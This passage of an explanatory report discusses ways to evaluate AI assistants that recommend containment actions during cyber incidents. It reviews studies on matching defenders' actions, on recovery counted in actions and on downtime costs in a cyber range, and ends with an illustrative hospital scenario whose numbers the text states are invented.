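Evaluators can also judge containment advice by comparing it with the actions of people who stopped the attack. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, built a program that searches security logs, condenses the results and gives the relevant ones to an LLM. They tested it on records of an exercise in which attackers broke into a Windows network and tried to disrupt an industrial control system. The defenders stopped the attackers before they reached the control system.

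The researchers split the attack into three windows of about five minutes each. For each window, the LLM listed the attacker's steps and recommended defenses. Claude Sonnet 4 found 25 of the 26 steps. The table compares its recommendations with the defenders' actions. The domain controller is the server that checks logins, and the ticket key protects the network's login tickets.

| Window | What the defenders did | What Claude recommended | Recall | Precision |
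|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoked a certificate, reset the ticket key, restarted the domain controller | The same three, plus disabling a user and resetting a password | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| 2 | Reset the ticket key, restarted the domain controller, reset a password, disabled a user | Disabling the user, resetting the ticket key, restarting the domain controller | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 3 | The same four as in window 2 | Revoking the certificate, disabling the user, restarting the domain controller | 2/3 | 2/3 |

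On average, Claude recommended 89% of the actions the defenders took (recall), and they carried out 76% of its recommendations (precision). In windows 2 and 3, disabling a user also counts as resetting that user's password, which leaves three actions to match.

The scoring counts advice to isolate the domain controller as advice to restart it because both take the server offline, but the two actions differ in downtime and security. A restart might take ten minutes, while an isolated server stays cut off until someone reconnects it. If the network has no other domain controller, staff may be unable to log in during that time. Isolation may also keep out an attacker whose access would survive a restart.

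All three windows include a match on this action, and the scores don't separate restarting from isolating. If Claude had recommended isolation every time and received no credit for it, its average recall would be 56% and its precision 47%. Those figures assume the largest difference the rule could make, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

Timing affects the score too. In window 1, advice to disable the user and reset the password counted as an error, although the defenders did both in window 2. Counting this early advice as correct would raise average precision to 89%.

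Even a perfect match would be only indirect evidence of fit. The defenders' actions worked, but a different plan might have worked with less disruption. People in an exercise may also restart a server more readily than they would if customers or patients depended on it. The defenders' choices reflect what their own team could do and approve, and another organization might not be able to copy them. With only three windows from a single exercise, one more missed action would lower average recall by 11 percentage points.

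Cadet and colleagues also point out that people's decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time. A program that gives advice in under a minute may therefore save little time if the person who can approve the advice is asleep.

### Recovery time measured in actions

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, score response plans by "recovery time". Their system uses an LLM to propose three possible next actions and predict how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions agree closely enough, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it asks for feedback, for example from a security expert or a test on a virtual copy of the network, and tries again. It measures agreement as

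*λ* = exp(−0.9 × *V*),

where *V* is the average squared distance of the three predictions from their mean. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 give *V* = 2/3 and *λ* = 0.55. The system needs a score above 0.9 to continue, so it would ask for feedback. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three have to be the same.

A plan achieves recovery when it has contained the attack, established how far the attack spread, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, protected against a repeat, and restored services. The reported recovery time is the number of actions this takes. On 25 incidents from four public datasets, the system averaged 12.0 actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three larger models compared, averaged 16.2.

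Measuring recovery time in actions can give very different results from measuring it in minutes. In one example, the best plan for dealing with ransomware has six actions, each of which adds 1 to the recovery time. One is to unplug the infected server and block the attacker's address, which might take a few minutes. Another is to upgrade every server from Windows XP, which could take weeks.

The evaluation accounts for business disruption only indirectly. The prompt includes an instruction to minimize unnecessary disruption, and a plan isn't complete until services are running and users have access again. An action also counts as a hallucination if it doesn't shorten the expected recovery. Shutting down an unrelated system would therefore count as one, since somebody would have to restart it. But two six-action plans would get the same score even if one closed the business for ten minutes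 and the other for three days.

Hammar and colleagues counted actions because the number doesn't depend on how an organization carries them out, and they suggest adding a measure of service availability where availability matters. The count also leaves out requests for feedback, which averaged 2.24. If a security expert has to answer them, they take up staff time during the incident.

### An experiment that charged for downtime

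In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured the harm caused by both a cyberattack and the response to it. They built a network of 37 virtual computers, with simulated staff who sent emails and opened files, and ran an automated attack on it for two hours at a time. Defenders could shut a computer down or isolate it from other parts of the network.

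An outside party rated each type of computer from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each time step, the penalty for a computer under the attacker's control is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty is the availability rating for a computer the defender has shut down, and half that rating for an isolated one. For an office computer with ratings of 2, 5 and 5, the penalty per step is 7 if the attacker controls it and 2.5 if it is isolated. Ignoring any spread to other computers, isolating it as a precaution is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have more than a 36% chance (2.5 / 7) of taking control.

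Of the three automated defenders, none of which was an LLM, one followed a simple rule of responding to every sign of attack, and two had learned by trial and error in a simulator. *SENTINEL-RL* proposes the same kind of training for containment decisions, leaving the LLM to summarize alerts and write reports. The table shows average total costs with simulated staff at work, so lower is better. The narrow attack headed for the payroll server by the fastest route, while the broad one chose its targets more randomly.

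| Defender | Narrow attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every sign of attack | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false and missed alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

During the narrow attack, doing nothing led to smaller losses than any automated defense. The first trained agent limited the attacker's damage to 1,435, compared with 2,141 for the people, but its own shutdowns and isolations caused losses of 11,770, compared with 815 for theirs. A score that counted only the attacker's damage would have ranked this agent above the people.

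The human results come from only five volunteers with experience reading logs. The ranking also depends on the ratings. If the defenders behaved the same way, the best agent would beat doing nothing in the narrow attack only if the ratings for confidentiality and integrity were about 3.4 times as high. An organization that holds secret designs might choose ratings that high, but one that runs an emergency call line might not.

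Two problems in the experiment could also happen in a real organization. The first version of the isolation command cut off the computer's alerts to the SOC, so the defender could no longer see activity on it. The simulated staff also kept turning computers back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed their ability to do so. A hospital can't take that ability away from its nurses, so a plan to shut down a ward computer should include telling the ward why.

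The experiment penalizes every step that a computer is unavailable, which comes closer to measuring lost service than some other benchmarks do. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a simulated cyber-defense benchmark, found that an agent receives a fixed one-point penalty for a machine's downtime when it orders a restoration. The penalty applies even if the agent is still busy with an earlier restoration and the simulator ignores the new order.

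### Scoring two containment plans

Other evaluations cover part of what a manager would want to know before approving a plan. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists many evaluations that measure response time and describes one that weighs stopping the attacker against keeping the network working. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) totals security agents' spending on models and paid look-ups, but leaves out the time analysts spend reviewing the agents' work. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a prototype that ranks containment options by company policy and business impact.

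The following scheme is a synthesis of these ideas, and nobody has tested it. For each plan, evaluators record four things:

- **Threat contained:** how many minutes pass before the attacker is cut off, and what the attacker could still reach.
- **Service lost:** how many minutes each service is unavailable, with separate figures for the attack and the response.
- **Staff needed:** how many minutes each role has to spend, including time to read and check the advice.
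- **Approvals required:** who has to agree, how long it takes to reach them, and what staff do in the meantime.

Suppose that at 10 p.m. a hospital's security operations center finds an attacker on the server that sends laboratory results to the wards. The attacker logged in with a supplier's stolen password and is copying files out. Engineers start work at 7 a.m. Plan A is to isolate the server until an engineer has checked it. Plan B is to disable the supplier's account, block the server's internet access, and have an analyst watch the server overnight. All the numbers in the table are invented.

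| | Plan A: isolate the server | Plan B: restrict and watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying stops after | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| What the attacker could still reach | Nothing beyond the server | Other hospital systems, through any hidden program left on the server |
| Results service lost to the response | 548 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Analyst time | 2 minutes | 540 minutes |
| Other staff time | 300 minutes for laboratory staff to phone results through, 30 for an engineer | 30 minutes for an engineer |
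| Approvals | Head of nursing, 20 minutes to reach | None, because the SOC already has authority |

Plan B stops the copying sooner, because nobody has to wake the head of nursing, and it lets the wards keep receiving results. But it takes up an analyst's whole night. If the SOC has two analysts on shift, the other one can handle new alerts, but if it has only one, nobody is watching the rest of the hospital.

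A plan that loses more service can still be better if it makes a larger outage less likely. Suppose a hidden program could spread and take down 20 systems for two days each, a total of 57,600 minutes. Plan A loses 543 more minutes of service than plan B. If a minute of downtime matters equally on every system, plan A is worth the extra downtime when it lowers the chance of such a spread by more than 543 / 57,600, or about 1 percentage point, compared with plan B. The hospital may set that threshold higher if the emergency department needs blood results during the night, or lower if few patients are waiting for tests.

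The analyst could also follow a third plan, starting plan B at once while a colleague phones the head of nursing for advance permission to isolate the server if the attacker tries to reach another machine. This would stop the copying after 12 minutes and remove the 20-minute delay if the analyst later has to isolate the server. Evaluators should let the assistant propose such a plan instead of only asking it to choose between A and B.

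Simpler measures would miss much of this. Counting actions would favor plan A, which needs one action to contain the attack, while plan B needs two and overnight monitoring. Comparing the advice with what the hospital's defenders did in a past exercise would also favor plan A if they had isolated the server then, even on a night when ward staff badly needed the results.

The hospital could still set a gate, as in rubric scoring, by rejecting any plan that lets the copying continue for more than 30 minutes. Both plans would pass, so the hospital would have to compare the remaining entries one by one.

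The SOC can replace some of the invented numbers by timing a drill, including the phone call to the head of nursing. After a real incident, it can compare the actual figures with the assistant's estimates. If the assistant predicted 5 minutes of lost service and the wards lost 90, the SOC should find out why before relying on its next estimate.
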